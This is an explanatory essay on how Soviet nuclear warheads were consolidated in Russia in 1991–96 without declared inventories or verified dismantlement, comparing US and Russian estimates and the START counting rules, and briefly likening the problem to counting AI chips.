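# Soviet Warheads Returned to Russia Without Declared Inventories or Verified Dismantlement

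## The Soviet arsenal in 1991 and its return to Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear warheads were in four of the new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Over the next five years, all the warheads outside Russia were moved there. *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (Handler 1999) cites a White House figure of more than 6,000 warheads removed from the other three states. No government had declared how many warheads the Soviet Union possessed, and outsiders had little means to confirm that the warheads reached Russian stores or were later dismantled. Proposals to gather AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run AI models in data centres) into monitored facilities face a similar problem, because nobody has a trusted count of the chips.

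*Impact of Republic Sovereignty on Soviet Strategic Forces* (September 1991), a secret memorandum by the U.S. National Intelligence Council, estimated the Soviet arsenal at about 30,000 warheads, a third of them deployed and the rest in storage. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, gives a total of about 29,000. By her account, Ukraine inherited the third-largest arsenal in the world: 1,240 warheads on 176 intercontinental missiles, about 600 cruise missiles for 44 bombers, and about 2,600 shorter-range weapons. Kazakhstan had 1,040 warheads on 104 missiles and another 370 for its bombers. Belarus had 81 single-warhead missiles on road-mobile launchers and slightly more than 100 shorter-range weapons.

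### Warheads, strategic and tactical

A warhead is the nuclear explosive device that a missile, aircraft or gun delivers. A state can scrap a missile and keep its warhead in a bunker. Dismantling a warhead means separating its explosives from its nuclear material, but the plutonium and enriched uranium remain. Russia's atomic energy minister said that the material from one warhead filled three or four storage containers.

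Strategic warheads arm long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and the START treaties between Washington and Moscow limit them. Tactical, or non-strategic, warheads include nearly everything of shorter range: artillery shells, mines, anti-aircraft missiles, torpedoes, naval cruise missiles, the warheads of battlefield rockets, and bombs for smaller aircraft. No treaty limits their number. Budjeryn notes that the word "tactical" is now largely discredited, since using even a small nuclear weapon would have strategic consequences, but she keeps it because officials at the time used it.

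Outsiders could estimate the number of strategic warheads by counting the missiles and bombers that carried them. Missile silos are large and do not move, so the National Intelligence Council could list 90 silos at one Ukrainian base and multiply by the six warheads on each missile to get 540. Bomber weapons were harder to estimate because they were kept in nearby stores and the load varied with the mission. The Council attributed about 330 weapons to Ukraine's heavy bombers, while the later accounts that Budjeryn compares range from 588 to more than 1,000.

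This method fails almost completely with tactical warheads. The smallest Soviet nuclear shells fitted a 152-millimetre gun, and an observer who sees such a gun cannot tell how many nuclear shells exist for it, or whether any do. According to Handler, the army, the air force and the tactical air-defence units kept their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime. Special transport units stood ready to carry warheads from depots to firing units, and could as easily carry them to other depots. Satellites, which are among the remote sensors that arms controllers call national technical means, can photograph a depot's fences and bunkers but not what is inside the bunkers.

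Handler counted storage bunkers in declassified American satellite photographs and took a figure for the contents of each from a Russian newspaper's interview with an unnamed officer. He estimated that all the stores operating in 1998 could hold between 10,030 and 17,700 warheads, but their capacity is little evidence of how many they actually held.

Russian officials disagreed about tactical warheads too. In early 1992 Russia's vice-president, Alexander Rutskoy, said that nuclear weapons remained in the Caucasus. General Victor Samsonov, a former chief of the military district there, replied that the last had left before the summer of 1990, and wondered whether Rutskoy had confused warheads with dual-purpose launchers.

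### Custodians and storage sites

Three sets of custodians shared responsibility for the arsenal. The 12th Main Directorate of the defence ministry took possession of each warhead when it left the factory, controlled its movements, serviced it, and set the security rules for the other custodians. It also ran the large national stores. Handler counts 29 of these in the Soviet Union, and the National Intelligence Council counts 28.

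In 1991 each of the five armed services held warheads for its own units in regional stores and front-line depots, and a "6th Directorate" within each service kept the accounts. The 12th Main Directorate did not begin to take over these duties until 1998, starting with the navy and the air force, so several organisations kept the records throughout the withdrawals.

Minatom, the Ministry of Atomic Energy, owned the plants that assembled and dismantled warheads. The two with large military stores beside them were in Sverdlovsk-45 and Zlatoust-36, closed towns in the Urals. An artillery shell due for destruction might therefore move from an army depot to a store of the 12th Main Directorate and then to a Minatom plant, changing custodian each time.

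Consolidation, the movement of dispersed warheads into fewer sites under one holder's control, greatly reduced the number of storage sites. American officials estimated that there were some 500 to 600 sites in the last Soviet years and fewer than 100 by the mid-1990s. The earlier figure is uncertain because one CIA statement put the number at over 600 in the Soviet Union alone, while another put it at over 500 including eastern Europe. For the later figure, Handler relies partly on a passing remark by the Russian defence minister, who said in 1997 that Russia could not accept a ban on anti-personnel mines because it needed them to protect 80 nuclear installations.

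Fewer sites are easier to guard, and Handler thought they might also simplify the accounting. But the speed of the move strained storage capacity. In the spring of 1992 General Sergei Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate reportedly said that every store was full, and a group of Russian analysts later estimated that the defence ministry's rear-area stores had held 135 to 220 per cent of their nominal capacity.

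### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The Soviet military began withdrawing tactical warheads before any public announcement. General Viktor Esin, a former commander in the strategic missile forces, told Budjeryn that secret withdrawals from eastern Europe, the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus started in the late 1980s. When Western newspapers reported such movements in 1990, Moscow denied them.

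After the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, a quiet precaution became public policy. Washington worried about the control of Soviet weapons and wanted a quick response. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced unilateral US measures and asked the Soviet Union to take similar ones. Gorbachev responded with Soviet pledges on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin, by then in charge of Russia's nuclear policy, added to them on 29 January 1992. These statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The table lists their pledges on tactical weapons, drawing on Skootsky (1995), in *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, for Bush and on Handler for much of the rest. A dash means that neither account gives a pledge for that type.

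| Weapon type | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells | Withdraw and destroy all | Destroy all | Destroy all; production already over |
| Warheads for short-range ground missiles | Withdraw and destroy all | Destroy all | Destroy all; production already over |
| Nuclear mines | – | Destroy all | Destroy all; production already over |
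| Naval weapons | Remove from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many, store the others | Remove from ships, submarines and naval aircraft; store centrally, destroy some | Destroy one third |
| Anti-aircraft warheads | – | Remove to central bases; destroy some | Destroy half |
| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Keep some with NATO in Europe | Store centrally if the United States does the same | Destroy half; store the others centrally if the United States does the same |

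The speeches also covered strategic forces. Bush took bombers off alert, along with the missiles already due for elimination under START I. Gorbachev did the same with his bombers and 503 missiles, and Yeltsin proposed that each country cut its strategic warheads to between 2,000 and 2,500.

In November 1991 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Vladimir Lobov, gave dates for fulfilling the Soviet promises: 1995 for naval weapons, 1996 for anti-aircraft warheads, 1998 for mines, and 2000 for artillery shells and tactical missiles. By 1997 the Pentagon's version of the schedule listed the end of 1996 as the completion date for the naval cut.

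Moscow promised to destroy a third of its naval weapons and half of its anti-aircraft warheads, but it had published no totals from which to calculate how many weapons that meant. The CIA could therefore give Congress only a wide estimate in May 1992, that the Soviet and Russian pledges covered between 5,000 and 12,000 tactical weapons.

None of the three statements provided for inspection. Each president said what his own side would do, and neither Skootsky nor Handler records any right for the other side to enter a depot, count a shipment or watch a warhead being dismantled. In 1999, Handler still described a system for making warhead dismantlement transparent as a proposal, and thought it could not be fully operating before 2001 or 2002. Neither side visited an operational nuclear weapons store of the other until April 1997, when an American general showed a Russian general around a base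 in Wyoming. The return visit followed in October, more than five years after the last tactical warheads had reached Russia.

The initiatives did offer speed and political cover. Budjeryn argues that they let Moscow continue its withdrawals openly, as part of an understanding with Washington, at a time when the breakaway republics might have objected.

### The withdrawals

On 21 December 1991, at Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, the four states with warheads on their soil agreed that all tactical warheads would go to Russia by 1 July 1992. An agreement in Minsk nine days later set a deadline of the end of 1994 for dismantling the strategic weapons in Ukraine. The tactical withdrawal finished about eight weeks early, despite a Ukrainian suspension that became public in March 1992. The strategic withdrawal ran late, first amid disputes over compensation and security guarantees, and then because Belarus's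 new president ordered a halt in July 1995.

| Warheads leaving | Class | Last departure | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | Tactical | July 1991 | Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary were clear in 1990; East Germany came last |
| Caucasus | Tactical | By summer 1990 | Rutskoy's claim in early 1992 that some remained |
| Baltic states | Tactical | By end of 1991 | – |
| Central Asia, with Kazakhstan | Tactical | By end of 1991 | One account has Kazakhstan's last leaving in January 1992 |
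| Belarus | Tactical | Late April 1992 | CIA testimony on 6 May that 50 to 100 were still there |
| Ukraine | Tactical | Night of 5–6 May 1992 | – |
| Kazakhstan | Strategic | 24 April 1995 | A Kazakh minister gave 21 May |
| Ukraine | Strategic | By 1 June 1996 | – |
| Belarus | Strategic | 23–27 November 1996 | Some reports had warheads leaving ahead of their missiles |

Handler assembled most of these dates from official announcements and press interviews. His sources for the tactical warheads were mainly Soviet or Russian officers, and American intelligence assessments sometimes lagged well behind their accounts. In September 1991 the National Intelligence Council judged that the general staff had removed "some" warheads from stores in the Caucasus and the Baltic states. If Samsonov was right, the last warheads had left the Caucasus more than a year earlier.

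The governments of the countries where the weapons were based sometimes knew even less. In February 1992 the president of Turkmenistan told US Secretary of State James Baker that his country had three sets of tactical nuclear weapons. Baker wrote in his memoirs that Washington already knew about them, and also knew that Moscow had disarmed and deactivated them without telling the Turkmens.

### Three separate questions

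Accounts of these years often conflate questions that require different evidence. One is how many warheads existed. Answering it requires a total, covering every warhead type and storage site, that someone outside the Russian government has reason to believe. In early 1993 the CIA told the Senate that it had a good understanding of where the weapons were, but that American intelligence lacked a complete accounting database, so its estimate of the total was subject to considerable uncertainty.

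The departure of warheads from a republic did not confirm their arrival in Russia. A Ukrainian officer could watch a depot being emptied and a train leaving, but only the custodians at the destination could see the train unloaded. On 6 May 1992, the day Russian officers announced that Ukraine was clear of tactical warheads, Zelentsov explained that some were still in transit by rail. He said most were in stores at the dismantlement plants and the others had gone elsewhere because the plants' stores did not have room for them all. To confirm arrival, an observer would have needed a list from the point of departure, access to several sites in Russia, and a way to tell that the items at both ends were the same.

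Warheads returned to Russia were not necessarily dismantled. They could sit in bunkers for years, and the pledges allowed Russia to keep half of its anti-aircraft warheads and two thirds of its naval ones. Evidence of dismantlement could come only from the Minatom plants or from the nuclear material that came out of them.

Answering any one of these questions does not answer the others. An inspector who watched every dismantlement at Sverdlovsk-45 could have reported how many warheads Russia had destroyed there, but not how many it still had. Perfect records of the rail shipments would have covered only the warheads that were moved by train, and the CIA estimated that two thirds of the Soviet arsenal was already in Russia before the last withdrawals began.

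## What a baseline declaration is, and what Moscow declared

Arms control agreements usually begin with a baseline declaration, in which each holder formally states how many items it has, what type they are and where they are. The declaration is correct if everything on the list is there as described, and complete if the holder has left nothing out. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which inspects civilian nuclear material, makes the same distinction in its training slides. It checks correctness to give assurance that a state has not diverted declared material, and completeness to give assurance that the state has no undeclared material.

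Correctness is much easier to check than completeness. If a state lists 120 warheads in a depot, inspectors can count them or open a random sample of containers. To check completeness, inspectors need either a right to search places that are not on the list or independent evidence of how many items the state ever made. Shea, in a policy brief on verifying the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, puts access to secret sites that may hold undeclared warheads among the most difficult challenges. Inspecting declared sites is also difficult, because a warhead's design is secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, brought together more than 40 experts on new approaches to verification, and part of their work, *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, deals with this problem.

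Moscow never made a baseline declaration for its warheads. It gave Washington a list of its long-range missiles and bombers under START I. For everything else, its officials gave only percentages and statements in speeches and press interviews.

### Percentages without a total

In April 1998 Russian representatives told NATO ambassadors that Russia had destroyed 80 per cent of the tactical weapons it had proposed to eliminate under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. To work out from this how many warheads were left, a listener would have needed the original stock of each type, the share of that stock which Russia had promised to destroy, and the share of the promise it had carried out. The surviving stock is then

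stock − (stock × share promised × share of the promise carried out).

The promised shares were public, but the size of the stocks was secret, so it was unclear how much of each promise Russia had carried out. The Russians also said that they had destroyed half of the anti-aircraft warheads, but Handler could not tell whether they meant half of all such warheads, which would fulfil the promise, or half of those due for destruction. If the stock had been 3,000, a figure used here only for illustration, 1,500 warheads would be left on the first reading and 2,250 on the second.

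An incomplete list makes this worse. If Russia had listed 3,000 anti-aircraft warheads and omitted another 400, those 400 would still exist after inspectors had watched it destroy every warhead on the list.

Viktor Mikhailov, the minister in charge of Minatom, reportedly said in March 1997 that Russia had scrapped half of its nuclear arsenal. Handler calculated that about 15,000 weapons might remain, but he had to assume that Mikhailov was starting from the 1991–92 arsenal of about 30,000. If Mikhailov meant the 1986 arsenal, which he had earlier put at 45,000, then 22,500 would remain. His remarks were also not a safe substitute for a declaration. In October 1993 his own ministry had warned that a total pieced together from his speeches "does not correspond to reality", but it did not supply a better one.

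### The START I data exchange

The formal list that Moscow did provide dates from September 1990, when the Soviet Union and the United States exchanged data for START I. The data covered missiles, launchers and bombers, base by base. It went into a Memorandum of Understanding attached to the treaty, and the parties updated it through the 1990s. The warhead numbers came from a counting rule that assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile or bomber, regardless of how many it carried.

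Article II of the *START Treaty* (US State Department) limited each side to 6,000 warheads "attributed to" its deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The SS-18, a heavy Soviet land-based missile, and the SS-24 each counted as ten warheads, the SS-19 as six and the SS-25 as one. The treaty allowed 154 heavy missiles and 1,540 warheads on them, which is ten per missile. A bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as eight warheads and any other heavy bomber as one. START II, the successor treaty, used numbers closer to the real loads, counting the two versions of the Bear bomber as six and sixteen warheads and the Blackjack as twelve.

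The exchange did not include spare warheads, warheads in storage from retired missiles, or any tactical weapons. When Handler applied the START II loads to the September 1990 list, he got 10,779 deployed strategic warheads. The whole arsenal held around 30,000, so the declaration, which counted warheads by formula, covered little more than a third of it.

The rule could also count warheads that were no longer deployed. Under START I, warheads counted until their owner destroyed the silo, cut the missile section out of the submarine or cut up the bomber. Handler estimated that in mid-1998 the treaty still attributed 704 warheads to 272 Russian missiles that were probably out of service. Of these, 400 were attributed to two Typhoon submarines. The navy had already launched and destroyed about 40 of the Typhoons' missiles but had not yet scrapped the submarines. But when Russia blew up a silo,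 the warheads attributed to its missile were dropped from the treaty's total, even if they were intact in a bunker.

New START, which followed in 2010, replaced part of this formula. It counts the warheads actually on deployed missiles but still counts each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). Stored warheads remain outside its limit.

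### Counting Ukraine and Kazakhstan

Handler gives five totals for the strategic warheads in Ukraine at the end of 1991. Four come from the treaty data and differ only in the counting rule and in whether he updated the list for bombers that arrived after September 1990. The fifth comes from a 1996 briefing by the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the Pentagon helped pay for dismantling former Soviet weapons.

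Any claim of progress depends on which total is used. In October 1994 Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress that Ukraine had taken 610 of its 1,734 warheads off deployment. The last column of the table shows what share 610 would be of each total.

| Basis of the count | Missile warheads | Bomber weapons | Total | 610 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I rule, September 1990 list | 1,240 | 274 | 1,514 | 40% |
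| START I rule, updated list | 1,240 | 354 | 1,594 | 38% |
| START II loads, September 1990 list | 1,240 | 494 | 1,734 | 35% |
| START II loads, updated list | 1,240 | 580 | 1,820 | 34% |
| Pentagon briefing, 1996 | – | – | 1,984 | 31% |

All the variation among the first four totals comes from the bombers. Ukraine gained a net ten bombers after the first exchange, and at eight warheads each they account for the increase from 1,514 to 1,594. The 1996 figure is harder to explain. The briefing labelled its numbers "1990 MOU Levels", after the Memorandum of Understanding, but they match none of Handler's calculations from that document. It listed 225 warheads for Belarus, which had 81 single-warhead missiles. Spares in storage might account for the difference, but the treaty data did not include spares.

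Russian custodians presumably had an actual count. In November 1993 General Yevgeny Maslin of the 12th Main Directorate said that Ukraine had 1,200 warheads for its missiles and 600 for its bombers, close to the fourth total in the table. But he gave these round numbers to a newspaper, and outsiders could not check them against any records.

In Kazakhstan, too, the discrepancy involves the missiles. The treaty count was 1,040 warheads, ten for each of the country's 104 SS-18s. In early February 1995 Colonel General Igor Sergeyev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Russia had withdrawn 632 warheads from Kazakhstan and that 266 remained. That makes 898, which is 142 fewer than the treaty count. Handler thinks Sergeyev was probably speaking only of the missile warheads. He suggests that some of the SS-18s may have been versions that carried fewer than ten warheads, or that Moscow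 may have removed some warheads before the Soviet Union collapsed.

American intelligence gives some support to the first explanation. In September 1991 the National Intelligence Council attributed 986 warheads to the same 104 missiles, 54 below the treaty figure. That is exactly the total if six of the 104 missiles had single warheads. Another 88 warheads would remain unexplained. They may have been removed early, or Sergeyev's figures may contain a mistake or omission. Handler had only a newspaper interview to guess from, but if Moscow had declared the load of each missile, inspectors could have traced the discrepancy to a particular silo and its records.

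The weapon count for the 40 bombers in Kazakhstan, all Bears, also varied. It was 320 under the START I rule, 370 under START II and 240 according to the National Intelligence Council, which assumed six per bomber.

In May 1995 Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that over 1,400 warheads had returned to Russia from Kazakhstan. The START II count for Kazakhstan's missiles and bombers together is 1,410. The match suggests that, once the bases were empty, the Pentagon may have reported the treaty count as the number of warheads returned. If so, Slocombe's figure is not evidence of how many warheads actually returned.

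### The 1991 list of 3,429 warheads

Another total became public with the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). The Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, had obtained the National Intelligence Council's September 1991 memorandum. The Archive says the memorandum contains a "specific listing of every Soviet strategic warhead outside of Russia".

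The Council listed launchers and aircraft base by base and gave a number of warheads for each. For missiles, it included only operational launchers and the warheads deployed on them. For bombers, it left out aircraft in storage and those at training, production and flight-test sites, and multiplied the number of remaining aircraft by an assumed load. For example, it counted 204 weapons for the seventeen Blackjacks in Ukraine by assuming twelve per aircraft.

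The total also mixes categories, combining 2,298 warheads on land-based missiles, 570 weapons for heavy bombers and about 560 for medium bombers. Of the bombers, the START limits cover only the heavy ones. Without the weapons for medium bombers, the total is 2,868, which is below all five totals Handler gives for the three republics together, from 2,928 to 3,671. The full total and the 3,311 that Handler uses in his own calculations count different things, although the two numbers are close.

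The list still made it possible to check what Moscow had declared. American analysts' own silo count gave the same totals as the treaty data, 176 missiles in Ukraine and 104 in Kazakhstan. If Moscow had understated its silos, the two counts would have differed. After the withdrawals, Washington could also use the list to identify which bases should be empty.

The US estimate of the Soviet stockpile was too imprecise to show whether a warhead was missing. In December 1991 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said on television that if the Soviet Union had 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 per cent, as many as 250 could still escape. In May 1992 the CIA put the margin of error on its estimate of 30,000 at 5,000 either way, twenty times the loss Cheney had described. The Archive states that no warheads leaked. That may well be true, and no stolen warhead has come to light,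 but nobody could have established it by subtracting the number of warheads returned from the estimated total.

### Completeness in South Africa

During the same years, inspectors did assess the completeness of a former nuclear power's declaration. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that September. Four days later, the agency's General Conference called for verification that South Africa's inventory was complete (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, 1995). A team of senior inspectors started work in November and spent several months examining operating and accounting records from the years of production and analysing the type and quantity of the nuclear material. They relied on the South African authorities to let them into closed plants and old archives.

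On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had also built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Von Baeckmann and colleagues count seven devices of a simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The agency added weapons experts to the team and extended its task to the former weapons programme. South Africa invited the inspectors to every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023).

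Inspectors can use production records to estimate the total without relying on the declared stock. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into enriched product and depleted waste, which together must contain as much uranium-235 as went in. An inspector who knows how much uranium the plant took in and can measure the waste can calculate how much enriched uranium it should have made. If the state declares much less than that, some is missing. The calculation works even if the state never mentions weapons. Stumpf (1995), of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, calls the agency's inquiry a "completeness investigation".

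South African History Online reports that in 1995 the IAEA declared itself satisfied that all the material was accounted for and that the programme had ended. That judgement left some room for error, because the operating records came from the government under inspection and any balance calculated from years of plant data is uncertain. The inspectors had also arrived too late to compare a device with its design or watch one being dismantled. *South Africa* (2023), an archived summary of the announcement, records that South Africa said it had already destroyed all the components, drawings and computer software. The inspectors could account for the uranium, but for some of the weapons' history they had to rely on documents and on what South Africans told them.

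Russia's case was harder. It had tens of thousands of warheads, from several plants, and was keeping thousands of them in service. Its officials also distrusted requests for a list. In March 1992 the head of foreign intelligence, Yevgeny Primakov, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory in order to bring the weapons under US control. Meanwhile the dismantlement plants kept taking warheads apart. Handler pointed out in 1999 that if the plants were working fast, they would have finished most of the warheads due for destruction before the two governments could agree on how to verify the dismantlement.

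## How many tactical warheads there were

Moscow did not declare how many tactical warheads it had, so outsiders had to estimate the number. They based their estimates on the number of storage bunkers, the number of guns and aircraft that could deliver the warheads, the amount of nuclear material the Soviet Union had produced, or remarks by Soviet officials. Their estimates for 1991 ranged from 7,500 to 21,700.

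### Estimation methods and their errors

The error in estimates based on storage bunkers comes mainly from assumptions about how many warheads each bunker held. Handler assumed 100 to 200 per regional store, partly because of a 1979 study in which the CIA judged that 23 Soviet stores in eastern Europe could hold 2,070 to 3,970 warheads, or 90 to 172 each. Analyses after 1989 suggested that the lower figures were closer to the truth. But in the autumn of 1993, the store at the Pervomaysk missile base in Ukraine reportedly held six to eight times as many warheads as the rules permitted.

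A nuclear storage site may also be empty. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American analysts identified at least five nuclear storage bunkers at the Soviet missile sites in Cuba and another at Guanajay, but the US government was not sure that any warheads had reached the island. A Soviet general who helped plan the operation later wrote that 134 warheads were ashore, 88 of them at one storage site near Havana.

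Analysts could also estimate the number of warheads by multiplying the number of launchers, guns and aircraft by an assumed load, as they did for strategic forces. The load was much harder to judge for tactical weapons, and this was the main source of error. The CIA's secret memorandum *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (November 1991) lists about 9,000 nuclear-capable guns in active Soviet units but estimates only 1,500 to 3,000 nuclear shells, or one for every three to six guns. For short-range missiles, it gives 1,210 active launchers and 2,500 to 6,000 warheads. Assuming one more warhead per launcher would add 1,210 to the total.

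The CIA counted every weapon that could fire a nuclear warhead, whether or not it had a warhead or a trained crew, and cautioned that fewer would have nuclear missions. A drop in launchers was therefore poor evidence of a drop in warheads. The Soviet army had removed more than 300 older missile launchers from active units since 1989, but the CIA did not think such cuts had significantly reduced the army's ability to deliver nuclear weapons.

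Analysts can estimate a country's warheads from production by dividing the plutonium and enriched uranium it has made by the amount in an average warhead. The average is hard to know because designs vary so much. Handler thought about 5,200 of the tactical warheads awaiting dismantlement might be small devices without the second, thermonuclear stage of a larger weapon. In 1992 the US government told Congress that Russian plants had historically recycled material from old warheads into new ones, so adding up the warheads built over the years would count some of the material more than once.

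It is often unclear which warheads an official is counting. A total might include only warheads in service, or also retired ones waiting to be dismantled. In January 1992 General Colin Powell, the most senior American military officer, told the Senate that the former Soviet republics had 27,000 warheads. The CIA gave the Senate a figure of 30,000 that same month.

### The November 1991 memorandum

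The CIA wrote its memorandum to assess how Gorbachev's pledges of 5 October would affect the Soviet arsenal. It estimated that there were 7,500 to 15,000 tactical warheads at 146 storage sites, of which 118 served particular combat units and 28 were large national stores. The table compares its figures with two other estimates for 1991, both of which Handler reproduces. One is by Robert Norris and William Arkin, who published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that summer as part of the arsenal-tracking work of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The other is by Alexei Arbatov, who was deputy chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee. A dash means the estimate has no entry for that type.

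| Warheads for | CIA | Norris and Arkin | Arbatov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ground missiles | 2,500–6,000 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Artillery | 1,500–3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mines | 50–200 | – | 700 |
| Land-based air defence | – | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Tactical aircraft | 2,000–3,500 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Ships and submarines | 1,000–2,000 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Naval aircraft | 300–800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
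| Total | about 7,500–15,000 | 15,000 | 21,700 |

The memorandum says in one place that Gorbachev's unilateral pledges covered "more than half" of the tactical warheads, and in another "almost 75 percent". The smaller share includes only the warheads he promised to destroy, which were those for ground missiles, artillery and mines. They number between 4,050 and 9,200, which the CIA rounded to 4,000 and 9,000. That is 53 per cent of the low total and 60 per cent of the high one. The larger share, between 71 and 79 per cent, also includes 1,300 to 2,800 naval warheads that were to go into central storage. The remaining warheads were bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft, which Gorbachev would move only if Washington did the same.

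Both shares assume that the numbers for the army, navy and air force were either all at the low end of the estimates or all at the high end. If the army had few warheads and the navy and air force had many, carrying out the pledges would have destroyed only 39 per cent of the stock. In the opposite case, it would have destroyed 74 per cent. The CIA also counted all the naval warheads as stored, although Gorbachev had promised to destroy some of them.

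For years the public could not do this arithmetic. An earlier release of the memorandum, excerpted in the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*, shows both shares but has the warhead numbers blacked out. The Pentagon declassified a copy that includes the numbers in March 2016.

The CIA's total leaves out the warheads of land-based anti-aircraft missiles, which Gorbachev had also promised to withdraw. American analysts may have classed them as strategic. In September 1991 the National Intelligence Council listed up to 270 "strategic" anti-aircraft missile sites among the places that might hold warheads. Adding the 2,800 or 3,000 such warheads in the other two estimates would raise the CIA's range to roughly 10,300 to 18,000.

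Arbatov's total is still higher, mainly because he lists 7,000 weapons for tactical aircraft, twice the CIA's highest figure. His numbers for artillery and ground missiles fall within the CIA's ranges.

### American estimates from 1991 to 1998

American officials continued to give estimates through the 1990s, mostly in testimony to Congress. Handler collected them, and the table lists the main ones.

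| Date | Source | All warheads | Tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | CIA memorandum | – | 7,500–15,000 |
| December 1991 | CIA | 30,000, two thirds of them in Russia | – |
| January 1992 | Powell | 27,000 | – |
| May 1992 | CIA | 30,000, plus or minus 5,000 | – |
| February 1993 | CIA, admitting that it had no complete accounting database | 30,000 | – |
| January 1994 | CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 27,000 in Russia | – |
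| September 1994 | Pentagon | 25,000 | 6,000–13,000 |
| October 1995 | Pentagon | 20,000, plus or minus 3,000 | – |
| June 1996 | State Department | 25,000 | – |
| March 1997 | General Eugene Habiger, US Strategic Command | 20,000–25,000 | 7,000 to over 12,000 |
| November 1997 | Pentagon, for January 1997 | 25,000 | – |
| March 1998 | Habiger | 23,000–28,000 (Handler's sum) | 17,000–22,000 |

The estimated total fell to 20,000 in 1995 and returned to 25,000 a year later, though no one suggested that Russia had built 5,000 warheads in that time. The estimates had a margin of error of several thousand, so the changes may reflect only which agency gave the figure.

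The jump in the tactical estimate between 1997 and 1998 is harder to dismiss, since Russia said throughout that it was destroying these weapons. Officials might have decided that Russia was dismantling them more slowly than they had thought, but this cannot explain the whole increase. Even if Russia had dismantled no tactical warheads since 1991, it would have had at most 15,000 by the CIA's estimate of that year, or about 18,000 including air-defence warheads. Habiger's new range was 17,000 to 22,000. Either the earlier estimates had been too low, or he was now counting more kinds of warheads.

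Habiger's own figures suggest that most of the change in his tactical estimate came from what he was counting. In March 1997 the Pentagon estimated that Russia had around 6,000 strategic warheads. Adding Habiger's 7,000 to 12,000 tactical warheads gives 13,000 to 18,000, which is 7,000 short of his total of 20,000 to 25,000. Those 7,000 could have been retired warheads in storage. A year later he put the "gross number" of tactical weapons at 17,000 to 22,000. Handler added just over 6,000 strategic warheads and got a total of 23,000 to 28,000, which left no warheads unassigned.

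The tactical estimate rose by 10,000 while the total rose by only 3,000. If Habiger moved the 7,000 unassigned warheads into the tactical category, the remaining increase of 3,000 is smaller than the CIA's old margin of error. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, though "gross number" would be a natural phrase for a figure that includes retired warheads.

News reports differed on the size of Russia's tactical arsenal after Russian officials briefed NATO ambassadors in April 1998. Reuters reported that Russia had destroyed half of an arsenal of 10,000 to 12,000 tactical warheads, while the Associated Press reported that Russia was believed to still have up to 12,000.

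### Mikhailov's statements and Arbatov's total

As head of Minatom, Viktor Mikhailov was better placed than any foreign analyst to know the size of the arsenal. In February 1992 he told *The Washington Post* that the common estimate of 27,000 warheads was the lowest and was accurate to within 15 to 20 per cent. The newspaper calculated that the true number could be as high as about 32,000. In July he said that Russia had more than 25,000. In December he warned parliament that if Russia had to stop dismantling warheads, it would have 35,000 at the end of the century. That is more than the top of his February range, even though stopping dismantlement would not by itself increase the stock.

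His figures for 1986, about when the arsenal peaked, are also inconsistent. In June 1993 he said on television that there had been more than 40,000 warheads at the beginning of 1986 and that the number had since fallen by almost 15,000. In September he put the 1986 figure at 45,000. The Natural Resources Defense Council subtracted the 13,000 warheads that he said Russia had dismantled since 1987 and concluded that about 32,000 were left. In the spring of 1992, however, he had told a visiting group of physicians that the arsenal had shrunk by 15 to 20 per cent since 1986, which would have left between 36,000 and 38,250 of the 45,000 warheads.

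*The New York Times* reported the 45,000 figure on 26 September 1993. Five days later, Minatom warned about the minister's figures but did not say which of his statements was wrong.

Western and Russian estimates were not always independent of each other. The Natural Resources Defense Council had published estimates of 30,000 warheads for July 1990 and 27,000 for July 1991, the same totals that American officials used over the next few years. In his February 1992 remarks, Mikhailov was commenting on the 27,000 figure already in circulation and did not offer his own count. In 1992 a specialist at a Russian weapons laboratory called 30,000 "the most reliable" number but said it was not official. Foreign analysts who cited these remarks as confirmation may have been citing Western estimates that the Russians had repeated.

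Arbatov's 21,700 may have the same origin. *The Washington Post*'s unrounded upper figure was 32,400. Subtracting the 10,779 strategic warheads that Handler derived from the treaty data leaves 21,621, within 100 of Arbatov's total. Handler thought Arbatov probably had independent sources but warned that the number could have come from such a subtraction. If it did, Arbatov's figure for each weapon type would be a share of a Western estimate that a Russian minister had adjusted in an interview.

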